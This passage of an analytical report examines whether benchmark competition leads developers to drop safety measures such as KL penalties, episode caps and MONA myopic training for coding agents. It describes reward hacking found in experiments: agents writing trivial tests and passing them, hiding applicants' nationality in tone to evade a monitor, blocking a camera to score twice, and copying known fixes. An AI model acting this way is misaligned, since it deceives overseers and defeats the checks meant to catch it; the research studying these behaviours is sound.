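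The team blocked two commands that can reveal the known fix in a project's version history, even though allowing them could have raised the score. The agent got a warning if it tried to use them.

The developers of *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped the KL penalty because the reference policy and the model in training did not fit together in the memory of their two H100 chips. This is close to the hypothetical case of Larkfield, although the hardware left these developers little choice. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a second copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 64 gigabytes, most of the memory on an 80-gigabyte H100.

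By November 2026, researchers could treat a KL penalty of zero as a routine setting. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists a KL coefficient of 0.0 alongside the batch size and sampling temperature.

### Developers who kept or reworked the penalty

DeepSeek kept the KL penalty in its later work. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model trained on tasks that included 24,667 software problems with real tools. The model scored 73.1% on SWE-bench Verified and 46.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, ahead of the other open models in DeepSeek's comparison. The company found that the best penalty strength varied by subject, and that a weak penalty or none could improve performance in mathematics. The high coding scores don't prove that a strong penalty is harmless, because DeepSeek may have used a weak one for coding.

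DeepSeek also corrected a fault in the way GRPO estimates the divergence. Suppose the reference policy would choose a word 10% of the time, but the model in training now chooses it only 0.1% of the time. When the word comes up, the old formula pushes the model back towards it with a weight of 99, which is the ratio of the two probabilities minus 1. The corrected formula gives a weight of about 4.6, the natural logarithm of that ratio. DeepSeek says the overly large weights made training noisy and unstable. Skywork's researchers had used the old formula, so it may have caused part of the strong pull they saw.

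NVIDIA's ProRL, from May 2025, kept the KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent version of the model. The researchers argued that the case for removing the penalty came largely from teams that started with base models, whereas they themselves were starting with a model that could already reason well, and they wanted to keep training stable for much longer.

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter mathematics model for the Chinese company Ant Group, using the KL penalty in the first stage and dropping it in the next. When they tried the first stage without the penalty on a 104-billion-parameter model, the reward eventually crashed. The software that generated the attempts and the software that updated the model had assigned increasingly different probabilities to the same words. With the penalty, the difference stayed small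 and the reward kept rising.

After that stage, the team trained a fresh copy of the base model on the best answers, which gave it a steadier starting point. They then removed the penalty because it "would unnecessarily restrict further exploration". The score on AIME 2025 rose from 87.3% to 91.6% during the second stage, but the team had also changed how training counts long answers, so the whole gain can't be credited to removing the penalty. Tang and colleagues evidently treated the penalty as a tool to use only while it helped produce a good model.

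Two other teams found that training could collapse without the KL penalty. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that removing the penalty easily led to collapse, and that a penalty weight (β) of just 0.0001 prevented it. In the experiments for Target Policy Optimization, GRPO collapsed without a KL penalty when the reward came only at the end of an attempt. That penalty measured drift from the version of the model that had produced the latest attempts, rather than from a fixed starting point.

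The difference matters when someone reports that a coding agent "kept" its KL penalty. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025), which trained an agent to find the relevant code in a large project, also penalized distance from the previous version of the model. Like periodically replacing the reference policy, this limits how fast the model changes but not how far it eventually moves from its starting point.

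Other developers kept a fixed reference policy. *BoostAPR* (2026), a method for training models to repair programs, automatically adjusts the penalty to hold the divergence near a target of 0.1. It uses learned reward models as well as running the code, so the argument for dropping the penalty when verifiers are reliable doesn't fully apply. It also trains only a small set of added parameters, so a developer can recover the reference policy by switching them off instead of keeping a second full copy of the model. *GuirlVG* (2025), which trained models to locate buttons and other on-screen items, strengthens the penalty when the reward is high, because high-reward answers are the most likely to lead to over-optimization. Tuning the penalty improved its results. *SWE-MILE* (September 2026) still used a penalty coefficient of 0.001 for software-engineering agents.

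The table lists the main decisions for which the developers gave a reason.

| Date | Model or method | Main tasks | KL penalty | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GRPO | Mathematics | Included | To limit drift |
| March 2025 | *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | Reasoning | Removed | Better scores and stability, less computation and tuning |
| March 2025 | Dr. GRPO | Mathematics | Removed | Reliable verifier, less memory and computation, possibly better scores |
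| March 2025 | *DAPO* | Mathematics | Removed | The model moves far from its start anyway |
| May 2025 | *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | Mathematics | Removed | Score stopped improving |
| May 2025 | ProRL | Reasoning | Kept, with a changing reference policy | Stability in long training runs |
| June 2025 | *Magistral* | Mathematics and code | Removed | Drift happens anyway, unjustified computation |
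| July 2025 | DeepSWE | Coding agent | Removed | Freedom to move from the starting model |
| July 2025 | *UloRL* | Reasoning | Removed | Following DAPO |
| December 2025 | *DeepSeek-V3.2* | General, including coding agents | Kept, with strength varying by subject | Stability and performance |
| February 2026 | Song and colleagues | Coding agent | Removed | More aggressive optimization |
| May 2026 | *Aryabhata 2* | Science and mathematics | Removed | Not enough memory |
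| May 2026 | *BoostAPR* | Program repair | Kept, with automatic adjustment | To limit drift |
| July 2026 | Tang and colleagues | Mathematics | Kept at first, then removed | Stability, then exploration |

These examples are not a random sample, and they leave out the 2026 flagship models from several of the largest open-weight developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. The number of removals in the table is therefore weak evidence of how common removal is among the strongest models.

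Developers dropped the KL penalty in ten of the fourteen entries. They never mention a rival or a leaderboard in their ten explanations. They mention scores directly in only three, and saving memory or computation in four.

### What removal gains in score

Han, Krishnan and colleagues (*Self-Aligned Reward*, 2025) compared training with a KL penalty (β = 0.001) and without one. They used Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. Two of the three methods they tested reward more than correct answers. GRPO-O1 also rewards short answers, and SA-GRPO also rewards answers closely tied to the question.

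| Method | Accuracy with penalty (%) | Accuracy without penalty (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.37 | 53.97 | +0.60 |
| GRPO-O1 | 52.64 | 52.82 | +0.18 |
| SA-GRPO | 54.13 | 53.31 | −0.82 |

Most of plain GRPO's gain from dropping the penalty came from two of the benchmarks. On 933 AIME problems, it solved about three fewer without the penalty. SA-GRPO gave shorter answers without the penalty but got fewer of them right. Han and colleagues suggest that its second reward had become the stronger influence. Removing the penalty seems to have let each method optimize more strongly for whatever it rewarded most, which raises a benchmark score only if that is correctness.

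Other mathematics experiments found effects of different sizes. In Ackermann and colleagues' runs with a rule-based reward, the penalty hurt the smaller model much more than the larger one. Skywork's researchers used the same β as Han and colleagues but blamed the penalty for stopping progress.

The length of the answers may explain part of this, because the divergence adds up over every token the model writes. Suppose a model drifts from its reference policy by an average of 0.05 per token. In Han and colleagues' experiment, GRPO's answers averaged about 760 tokens, which would give a total divergence of 38. At β = 0.001, the penalty would be 0.038, which is small compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The reasoning model that Jin and colleagues trained, a smaller relative of Skywork's, began with answers of about 7,300 tokens, and the same drift would give a penalty of about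 0.37. For a coding agent that writes 50,000 tokens during a task, the penalty would be 2.5, which is more than the reward for passing. This is only a rough calculation, since training programs average the penalty in different ways, but it gives developers of long-running agents a technical reason to weaken the penalty even if they have no rivals.

There is much less evidence for coding agents. Lambert's TMax result concerns training reward, and none of the comparisons above measured the penalty's effect on SWE-bench or Terminal-Bench. The second condition for displacement, that the constraint lowered a headline score, is therefore supported for mathematics but not directly for coding agents.

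If plain GRPO's 0.6-point gain did carry over to SWE-bench Verified, it would amount to three more tasks solved out of 500. A difference that small is hard to detect in a single comparison, and a developer has little reason to give up something it values for a gain it can't see. This suggests that a higher score was probably not the main motive, and that the savings in memory and computation were the more obvious benefit.

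But three tasks can change a ranking when the leading scores are as close as they have been on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. A developer just behind a rival might remove the penalty and several other small obstacles, hoping the combined gain would put it ahead.

The first reading fits the published cases better. Most of these developers dropped the penalty as part of a training recipe, without reporting a test of how much it hurt performance, and several had practical reasons unrelated to the score. The second reading would apply mainly to companies competing for first place, which publish the least about their training.

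### How the removals fare on the four-part test

The Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork teams come closest to meeting the first three conditions. Both trained with the penalty, saw worse benchmark results and left it out. However, trying the penalty in experiments doesn't show that either team had an established practice to abandon. Their explanations also don't show that competition was the reason, which is the fourth condition, because a researcher with no rivals would also want a model that solves more problems.

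The evidence of competition is strongest for DAPO, because the team set out to match DeepSeek's score and advertised that it had beaten it. But the team did not report how much difference removing the penalty made. Its stated reason for the removal also did not involve DeepSeek's result, which it discussed openly elsewhere. Developers are unlikely to admit in a technical report that they sacrificed a safeguard for rank, so the team's silence about that motive is weak evidence against it. The evidence is a little stronger here because the team was open about competing with DeepSeek.

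SWE-Master is the most relevant case for coding leaderboards. Song and colleagues removed the KL penalty to optimise harder for a reward that copied SWE-bench's marking rule, and they compared their result with those of rival agents. But they did not report a version trained with the penalty, so its effect on the score is unknown. They may also have simply adopted what had become normal practice, since they said they were building on earlier reinforcement-learning methods, and by February 2026 several of those had no penalty.

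Mistral, the Aryabhata developers and the UloRL team are even weaker examples of competitive pressure. Mistral thought the penalty wasn't worth the computation it required, the Aryabhata developers couldn't fit it on their chips, and the UloRL team copied a training recipe. The k from the earlier game was probably zero or negative for all three, so they would have dropped the penalty without any competition.

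The developers explained removing the penalty in terms of stability, exploration and cost. None described it as protecting deference. If removing it did make some agents less willing to stop or ask, the developers probably lost that protection unknowingly rather than trading it for a higher rank.

Dropping the KL penalty took hold in mathematics training in the spring of 2025, when developers were competing on AIME scores, and DeepSWE's developers adopted the practice that summer. Competition over SWE-bench or Terminal-Bench therefore can't have started it, though competition over mathematics scores may have helped. Coding leaderboards could still make the change harder to reverse. A developer that restored the penalty today would need memory for a reference policy and would risk losing a few points while its rivals trained without the penalty.

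For closed models, even the first condition is usually impossible to check. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely disclose whether they use a KL penalty, how strong it is or which version of the model it is measured against. In 2025 the DAPO team complained that the makers of the leading reasoning models were concealing key details of their training, citing OpenAI's o1 announcement as an example. A launch announcement would probably look the same whether the company had dropped the penalty to overtake a rival or kept a strong one throughout.

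## Limits on how long and how far ahead agents are trained to act

Dropping the KL penalty means deleting a term from the training objective, but loosening a horizon limit may require only more memory or a longer timer. The term "horizon limit" covers three restrictions that have different effects on what an agent learns. Developers of coding agents have mostly relaxed caps on episode length, while the best-developed safety argument concerns myopic training.

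### Caps, discounting and myopic training

An episode cap stops an attempt after a set number of turns, tokens or hours. Discounting lets the attempt continue but shrinks the credit an action gets for later rewards. With a discount factor γ (gamma) of 0.99, a reward that arrives n steps later counts for 0.99^n of its value. Myopic training amounts to setting γ to zero, so an action gets credit only for the immediate reward.

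Suppose a coding agent's first action is to write tests for its own program. An overseer gives this action a reward of 0.6 if the tests are thorough and 0.5 if they are easy. The agent's last action is to submit the program, which earns a reward equal to the share of those tests that pass, on average 0.4 for thorough tests and 1 for easy ones. The actions in between earn no reward. The table shows the total credit for the first action.

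| Training | Steps in the episode | Weight of the final reward | Credit for thorough tests | Credit for easy tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| No discounting | 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| γ = 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| γ = 0.95 | 100 | 0.006 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Myopic (γ = 0) | 100 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Training on the two-step episode teaches the agent to write easy tests, because the first action gets credit for the reward it sets up. Training on the 100-step episode teaches it to write thorough tests if the training is myopic. Episode length therefore doesn't determine whether training is myopic. Capping the long episode at 50 steps would also keep the final reward from influencing the first action, but only because the episode would end before the agent could submit anything.

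The published coding agents are generally trained with a cap on how long they can act and no discounting. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) describes a method in which every step before the last earns zero, and training applies the result of the whole attempt to every token the agent wrote. DeepSWE's training works in much the same way. If a developer made this kind of training myopic and changed nothing else, only the final action would get credit. The agent might learn when to submit but not how to find a bug, so myopic training needs another source of feedback for the earlier steps.

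### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose such a source. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the team worked at Google DeepMind. Training goes through these steps:

1. The agent takes an action, such as writing a set of tests.
2. The environment returns an immediate reward, r_I, if there is one.
3. An overseer, which can be a person or another model, judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task and gives an approval reward, r_A. The overseer doesn't see what the action eventually leads to.
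4. The training update reinforces the action according to r_I + r_A and nothing else.
5. The agent takes its next action, which training treats as a separate episode one step long.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead credit the action with r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the action's own reward and r₂, r₃, … are the rewards that follow. A MONA agent can still carry out long plans, because the overseer can approve steps that help only later. But training reinforces only the steps whose value the overseer could foresee.

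The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets an undeserved reward through two or more steps that aren't enough on their own, such as writing easy tests and then passing them. Developers usually correct the reward after they notice a hack, which fails if nobody notices. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a KL penalty is an adequate substitute, because distance from the reference policy isn't directly related to how dangerous an action is.

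A short proof about incentives supports MONA. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, a reward that training counts. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, these causal chains run through every later state of the environment, but under MONA they stop at the current step. The agent still has a reason to impress the overseer now, but none to set up more reward for itself later.

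This is also the clearest argument that a horizon limit could preserve an agent's deference, because MONA doesn't reward an agent for what it gains later by avoiding an interruption. An overseer could approve of stopping to ask a question, which a verifier scores as zero. Both points are inferences from the method, since its experiments didn't include interruptions or give agents a chance to ask for help.

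### The three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues trained agents with MONA and with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. The methods differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier actions.

In the coding experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a simple Python problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. The researchers had told the agent to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times for a sorting problem, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more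 reward in training than the MONA agents but did worse on good tests they had not written.

The second experiment gave the same model invented loan applications. The model wrote a summary of each application that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any hint of nationality in the summary.

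The ordinary agent's decisions were almost perfect, though its penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. One applicant earned $355 a year more than she spent. When her application listed her as Welsh, which meant the loan should be approved, the agent wrote in its summary that she had a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it wrote that she had very little disposable income. The MONA agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and about 70% of them were correct, the most an agent could achieve without that information.

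The third experiment used a four-by-four grid where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates for neural-network agents, taken from the original team's saved results. With ordinary training, agents used this hack 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

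Farquhar and colleagues also tried horizons between one step and the full episode in this grid. Longer horizons led to more hacking, but when the overseer's judgments were very unreliable, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task. Some intermediate horizons gave good performance without hacking. When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons stayed safe, though a developer wouldn't know in advance how many steps the next hack would take.

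### What MONA would do to a benchmark score

The loan experiment shows most clearly how MONA could hurt a developer in a competition. A leaderboard that counted correct decisions would have put the MONA agent almost 30 points behind the agent trained without it, even though that agent's whole lead came from information it wasn't supposed to use.

The coding experiment suggests the opposite. SWE-bench uses tests that the agent didn't write and can't see, much like the tests on which the MONA agents did better. If ordinary training teaches an agent to corrupt its own reward, myopic training could raise its headline score. But most coding agents already train on tests written by people, and ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes directly for passing them. An overseer who judges each step separately would probably miss some unusual approaches that work. Farquhar and colleagues accept this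 drawback and illustrate it with a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first took the move for a mistake, so no overseer would have approved of it, and MONA would be unlikely to teach it.

None of the work discussed here compares MONA with ordinary training on SWE-bench or Terminal-Bench, so it is unknown how much MONA would lower a coding agent's leaderboard score, and it could even raise it.

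### Weak points and later work

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding experiment, some agents wrote programs that checked for each expected input and returned the matching answer. A penalty on long programs, rather than the myopic training, removed the incentive to do this.

The method also fails if the overseer's approval depends on results. The researchers tried judging each loan summary by whether a frozen copy of the model made the correct decision from it. The agent soon learned to steer the frozen copy through tone, and the hack returned. For coding agents, this rules out scoring each step by having a copy of the agent finish the task and then running the verifier.

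Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that a model could learn to plan ahead in its own reasoning even if training never rewarded it for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, and say that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee good behavior. Their experiments are also limited because they chose three settings in which ordinary training leads to reward hacking. They left out a fourth, in which agents bid in auctions, because ordinary training didn't produce the stable collusion they expected.

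In the loan experiment, the researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so it encouraged the agent to mention nationality. The ordinary agent still hid nationality. The researchers suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before training. If so, the monitor's feedback had little influence, and the experiment provides more evidence about the effect of short-sighted training than about the value of good approval.

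In the discussion of *MONA*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, one reader asked whether an agent that uses a computer would just learn actions that look good to the overseer but accomplish nothing. Shah replied that such an agent might sometimes click the wrong link but would probably still be useful. He suggested letting the overseer see the immediate effect of each action, but did not say how the agent would compare with one trained on outcomes.

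The original grid experiments calculated approval from a policy that already solved the task correctly, which no developer of a coding agent would have. Heath's follow-up tested an overseer that would be easier to build. Heath trained one classifier to predict the intended behavior and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked in testing, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

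That figure is weak evidence of how much a learned overseer would reduce performance after longer training, because the agent trained for only 1,536 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million. An agent that has barely learned the task also has few chances to hack. Because Heath's figures for ordinary training and standard MONA came from the original team's saved results, the study doesn't independently replicate the difference between them.

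### How long coding agents train

Meta's early SWE-RL project trained its model to write a complete fix in one pass, so there were no long episodes to cap. Later projects let the agent run commands and respond to the results over many turns. Scores didn't immediately improve. Golubev and colleagues' agent scored two points lower on SWE-bench Verified than SWE-RL's similarly sized model had six months earlier, though the two started from different models and used different harnesses.

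The limits in five open projects were:

| Project | Date | Limit in training |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-RL | February 2025 | One pass, with no turns |
| DeepSWE | July 2025 | 16,000 tokens in the released script, and 20 minutes |
| Golubev and colleagues | August 2025 | 65,000 tokens and 40 turns, then 131,000 tokens and 80 turns |
| Song and colleagues | February 2026 | 80,000 tokens and 100 turns, for recorded attempts |
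| *Explore More, Drift Less* | 2026 | 80 turns |

The caps rose sharply once agents began working over multiple turns, but these projects don't show a steady increase after August 2025. Differences in model size and hardware could hide a trend, and the table doesn't include closed developers.

At least one of the caps exists because of limited memory. Before training their agent to imitate recorded attempts, Song and colleagues discarded any attempt longer than 80,000 tokens or 100 turns. These made up only 5% of the successful attempts but were disproportionately likely to exhaust the chips' memory. Most tasks that the recorded agents solved took 20 to 60 turns, and the success rate fell as attempts got longer. On tasks like these, a developer would gain little from raising a 100-turn cap, even if its rivals were close.

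An agent can also work for longer than it did in training. The documentation for rLLM, the software behind DeepSWE, labels the released training script as using a context of 16,000 tokens. The context is the text the model can take into account at once, including the record of its earlier steps. Together AI evaluated the finished agent with 64,000 tokens and up to 100 steps. A later training stage may have used a longer context. If not, the training cap was a quarter of the length allowed on the benchmark, and such caps would do little to limit how long an agent can act once people use it.

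### Longer episodes or more training?

Golubev and colleagues, most of whom worked at Nebius AI, report scores from before and after they raised the cap. They trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in two stages and moved to the second after the agent's progress had begun to level off.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Context (tokens) | 65,000 | 131,000 |
| Maximum turns | 40 | 80 |
| Training tasks available | 7,249 | 2,028 |
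| Tasks per round | 300 | 100 |
| Batch size | 128 | 256 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 35.7% | 39.0% |
| SWE-rebench, May tasks | 36.5% | 35.0% |
| SWE-rebench, June tasks | 31.2% | 31.7% |

The 3.3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is too large to attribute to variation between runs, but longer episodes were only one of several changes. The second stage also added training and used a harder set of tasks. The researchers had removed tasks that the agent already solved about two-thirds of the time and tasks it had never solved. They also made the training updates slightly more conservative.

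The researchers also tested the second version of the agent with more context than the first, 131,000 tokens instead of 65,000. Together AI found that giving DeepSWE more than 32,000 tokens on the benchmark, with no further training, raised its score by at most two points. If Golubev and colleagues' agent responded similarly, the extra context could account for more than half of its gain.

Results on SWE-rebench, a collection of newer GitHub tasks, also call for caution. The score fell by 1.5 points on the May tasks and rose by half a point on the June tasks. The published percentages imply only about 40 tasks in each set, so a real improvement of a few points could easily go undetected. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would need to train a third version of the agent on the harder tasks for just as long, but under the old limits, and test it with the full context.

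Longer episodes also helped agents in a different kind of task. Kalyan and Andrews, in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Multi-Turn Search Agents*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to search legal documents. It reached 85% accuracy, compared with 78% for much stronger general models. When they limited the number of turns in training and testing, agents allowed more turns did better. Legal search isn't coding, but the finding makes it more plausible that part of the gain on SWE-bench came from longer episodes.

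Newer benchmarks reward much longer work. Terminal-Bench has an eight-hour limit, and MirrorCode requires agents to rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing their source code. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest of these would take a human engineer weeks or months. One attempt at one of the largest tasks ran for 19 days and cost $2,600, while many software benchmarks limit spending to $1–$10 per task. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, solving 56% of the programs.

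Training on episodes that long is impractical. If each update had to wait for a 19-day attempt, a run of 200 updates like DeepSWE's would take more than ten years. Eight attempts at one such task would cost about $20,800. Developers therefore have to train on shorter tasks and hope that the skills carry over, or find ways to learn from part of an attempt. Competition can raise the cap on episode length, but time and money would keep it well below the length of the longest benchmark tasks.

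### Penalties for taking too long

While they raised the cap, Golubev and colleagues kept a penalty for long attempts, which they had adapted from DAPO. An attempt of n turns, where n is at least 10, earned:

reward = pass − (n − 10)/(T − 10)

Here pass is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't, and T is the maximum number of turns. The reward therefore depended on the number of turns as well as on whether the tests passed. Raising T from 40 to 80 also cut the penalty for each extra turn by more than half, as these rewards for successful attempts show.

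| Turns used | Reward with a 40-turn cap | Reward with an 80-turn cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| 80 | Not possible | 0.00 |

In the first stage, an agent that fixed the bug in 40 turns earned no more reward than one that failed in ten. The slow success still counted for more than a slow failure, which earned −1, because training compares attempts at the same task. In the second stage, the agent took substantially more turns on average, as one would expect when it was allowed more turns and penalized less for using them.

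Golubev and colleagues warn against leaving attempts that hit a limit out of training, as DeepSWE does. In their own experiments, the longest attempts were often ones in which the agent kept repeating itself, and an agent that is never penalized for this may not learn to stop.

Neither approach gives an agent a reason to ask for help when it is stuck. Golubev and colleagues instructed the agent not to ask questions, since only an automated system would receive them. They note that the reward encourages an agent to submit a fix "at any cost", and that agents for real use must learn when to abstain. Longer episodes under the same instructions and reward give an agent more practice at finishing alone. This could make it less inclined to stop and ask, even if the developer raised the cap for purely technical reasons, but the study didn't measure this effect.

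### Displacement and deterred adoption

The second stage of Golubev and colleagues' training partly fits the pattern for displacement. The team raised an existing cap when progress slowed, and the agent then scored higher on a prominent benchmark. However, the effect of the cap itself is uncertain, and the researchers said they wanted the agent to tackle more complex problems. They compared their agent with rivals but never gave competition as the reason for the change. They also kept both a cap and a length penalty.

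The main benefit of the 40-turn cap was probably to save computation, and nothing suggests that the team valued it as a safeguard. A developer that pays for longer episodes only because a rival has pulled ahead would meet all four conditions for displacement, and k in the earlier game would be positive, but the developer would be giving up money. A displaced cap would therefore be evidence of a displaced safety measure only if the developer had wanted the cap for safety.

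Myopic training has a stronger safety rationale, but it is harder for leaderboards to push developers to drop it because there is little sign that any adopted it. All the coding agents in the table learned from whole attempts except SWE-RL, which had only one step to learn from. None of this evidence shows a frontier developer using or testing myopic training on a production model, though closed developers could have tested it without publishing the results.

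A weaker claim is that fear of falling behind rivals kept some developer from training its agents myopically in the first place. This is plausible because MONA gives up measured reward by design, and a company that expects lower scores may never try it. There would then be no removal to document.

The few public statements on the subject support other explanations. When a reader of the blog post asked Farquhar and colleagues why companies hadn't already adopted the method if it worked, Shah declined to speculate publicly because he worked at such a company. But he added that he could suggest improvements at every leading laboratory, so companies may simply have neglected the method. He also expected MONA to lower measured reward, and said "you probably don't want to use MONA" on the models of the time because there was little serious reward hacking to prevent. The paper also advises against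 using it on current systems, whose potential for harm it describes as limited.

That advice is from early 2025, and the assumption that serious hacking is rare now looks weaker. Cursor's audit of Claude Opus 4.8, for example, found that most of its successes on SWE-bench Pro involved looking up the known fix. The paper also contains one warning for systems of its own time. Developers who include a monitor in the reward shouldn't use later rewards to reinforce earlier actions across the full episode unless they can tolerate an agent that learns to hide its reasoning. A developer that ignored this warning to protect a headline score would be a better example of deterred adoption than one that followed the paper's general advice.

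Another possible reason is the number of judgments the method requires. In a training round like DeepSWE's, with 512 attempts, an overseer that judged 40 steps per attempt would make 20,480 judgments, while the verifier runs 512 times. Shah also recalled that the team had struggled to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models in more realistic settings, and that its core members had since moved to other projects. Even a company with no competitors might have passed over a method that required so much oversight and was largely untested.

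Internal records would be the best evidence that leaderboards deterred developers from adopting myopic training. They might show, for example, that managers rejected a proposal to use it because a trial had lowered their agent's score against a named rival. If a company trained its internal agents myopically but not the ones it entered on leaderboards, competition for rank would be a more likely explanation than cost or doubts about the method. Outside researchers could test part of the claim by training two versions of an open-weight coding agent, one with MONA and one without, and running both on SWE-bench or Terminal-Bench. If the MONA version scored as well, that would suggest the method doesn't lower scores, although developers might still have avoided it because they expected it to.

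## Safety measures developers kept or added despite competition

In 2026, several developers in a close race accepted lower scores for the sake of safety, which should be rare if competition for rank regularly displaces constraints that lower scores. These cases are weaker evidence against displacement when the score that fell was on a test nobody advertises, because that loss doesn't lower a developer's rank.

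### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack data

The Chinese company Moonshot announced its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company built it by giving the earlier Kimi K3 much more reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of tasks. As training increased, the model also got steadily better at breaking into software. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public release, the company removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

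Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts on an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the agent's choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. The cuts doubled the failure rate but left most of the improvement over Kimi K3, which had solved only 33.3%.

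Cutting K3.1 Pro's hacking skills lowered its score enough to put it behind a competing open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. K3.1 Pro finished almost five points behind, but would have led by almost five without the cuts. Moonshot published the result to show restraint, not to compete for first place on the test.

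The coding score Moonshot did advertise was 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. By Moonshot's own figures, that put K3.1 Pro well ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The benchmark has 66 tasks, so the gap to Opus 5.5 is less than one task. If the data removal lowered K3.1 Pro's score by even one point, the model would have beaten Opus 5.5 without it. Moonshot kept the data removal in the situation where the game described earlier predicts the most temptation to drop it.

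It is unknown whether the cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's Terminal-Bench score. The comparison with and without them covers only the hacking test, and K3.1 Pro's score can't be compared directly with its predecessor's because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an easier version. Moonshot reports gains over K3 "in every domain", but K3.1 Pro might have gained more without the cuts. Since the company kept the general coding tasks, any loss was probably small.

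Moonshot also had practical reasons for restraint. British and American government agencies had tested K3 on a simulated attack on a company network, and TechInformed reports that it completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for the previous best open-weight model. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself once someone directed it and gave it initial access. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users running their own copy can remove any filter around it, so changing the training was one of the few precautions that might last.

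### Claude's safeguards and their cost in points

Anthropic keeps its models' weights private and could therefore restrict Claude Fable 5 after training. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that queries on some topics, such as cybersecurity, go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The company made the safeguards cautious and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

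How much Fable 5's score drops depends on how the tester treats the queries it refuses. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and from second place to 94th, when refusals counted as failures. Letting Opus 4.8 answer the refused questions restored nearly all of the lost score. Moonshot's comparison table for K3 lists Fable 5 at 92.6% with Opus 4.8 as the fallback.

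The substitute recovers less on coding tasks. In the Vals AI test of Fable 5.1, the substitutes completed 16 of the 23 Terminal-Bench 2.1 attempts they took over. Fable 5.1 completed about 86.5% of the attempts it handled alone. If the 23 were no harder, it would have completed about 20 of them, so the safeguards lowered the score by roughly four attempts out of 267, or 1.5 points. This estimate is rough because tasks that trigger a safeguard may well be harder than average.

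A loss of 1.5 points can decide first place on this benchmark. In Moonshot's table, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8%, Kimi K3 88.3% and Fable 5, with its substitute, 88.0%. Solving one more of the 89 tasks would have moved Fable 5 from third to first. Anthropic kept the safeguards in the 5.1 and 5.2 releases, although it had said it was working to reduce false alarms.

This is better evidence against displacement than Moonshot's case, because the safeguards lower the model's score on a coding benchmark that developers feature at launches. But the safeguards filter what users can get from the finished model. They don't restrict how Anthropic trains it or make it more willing to stop or accept correction. Anthropic also sells the same model with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos, so it doesn't have to give up the capability or the customers who most want it.

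### A cancelled release

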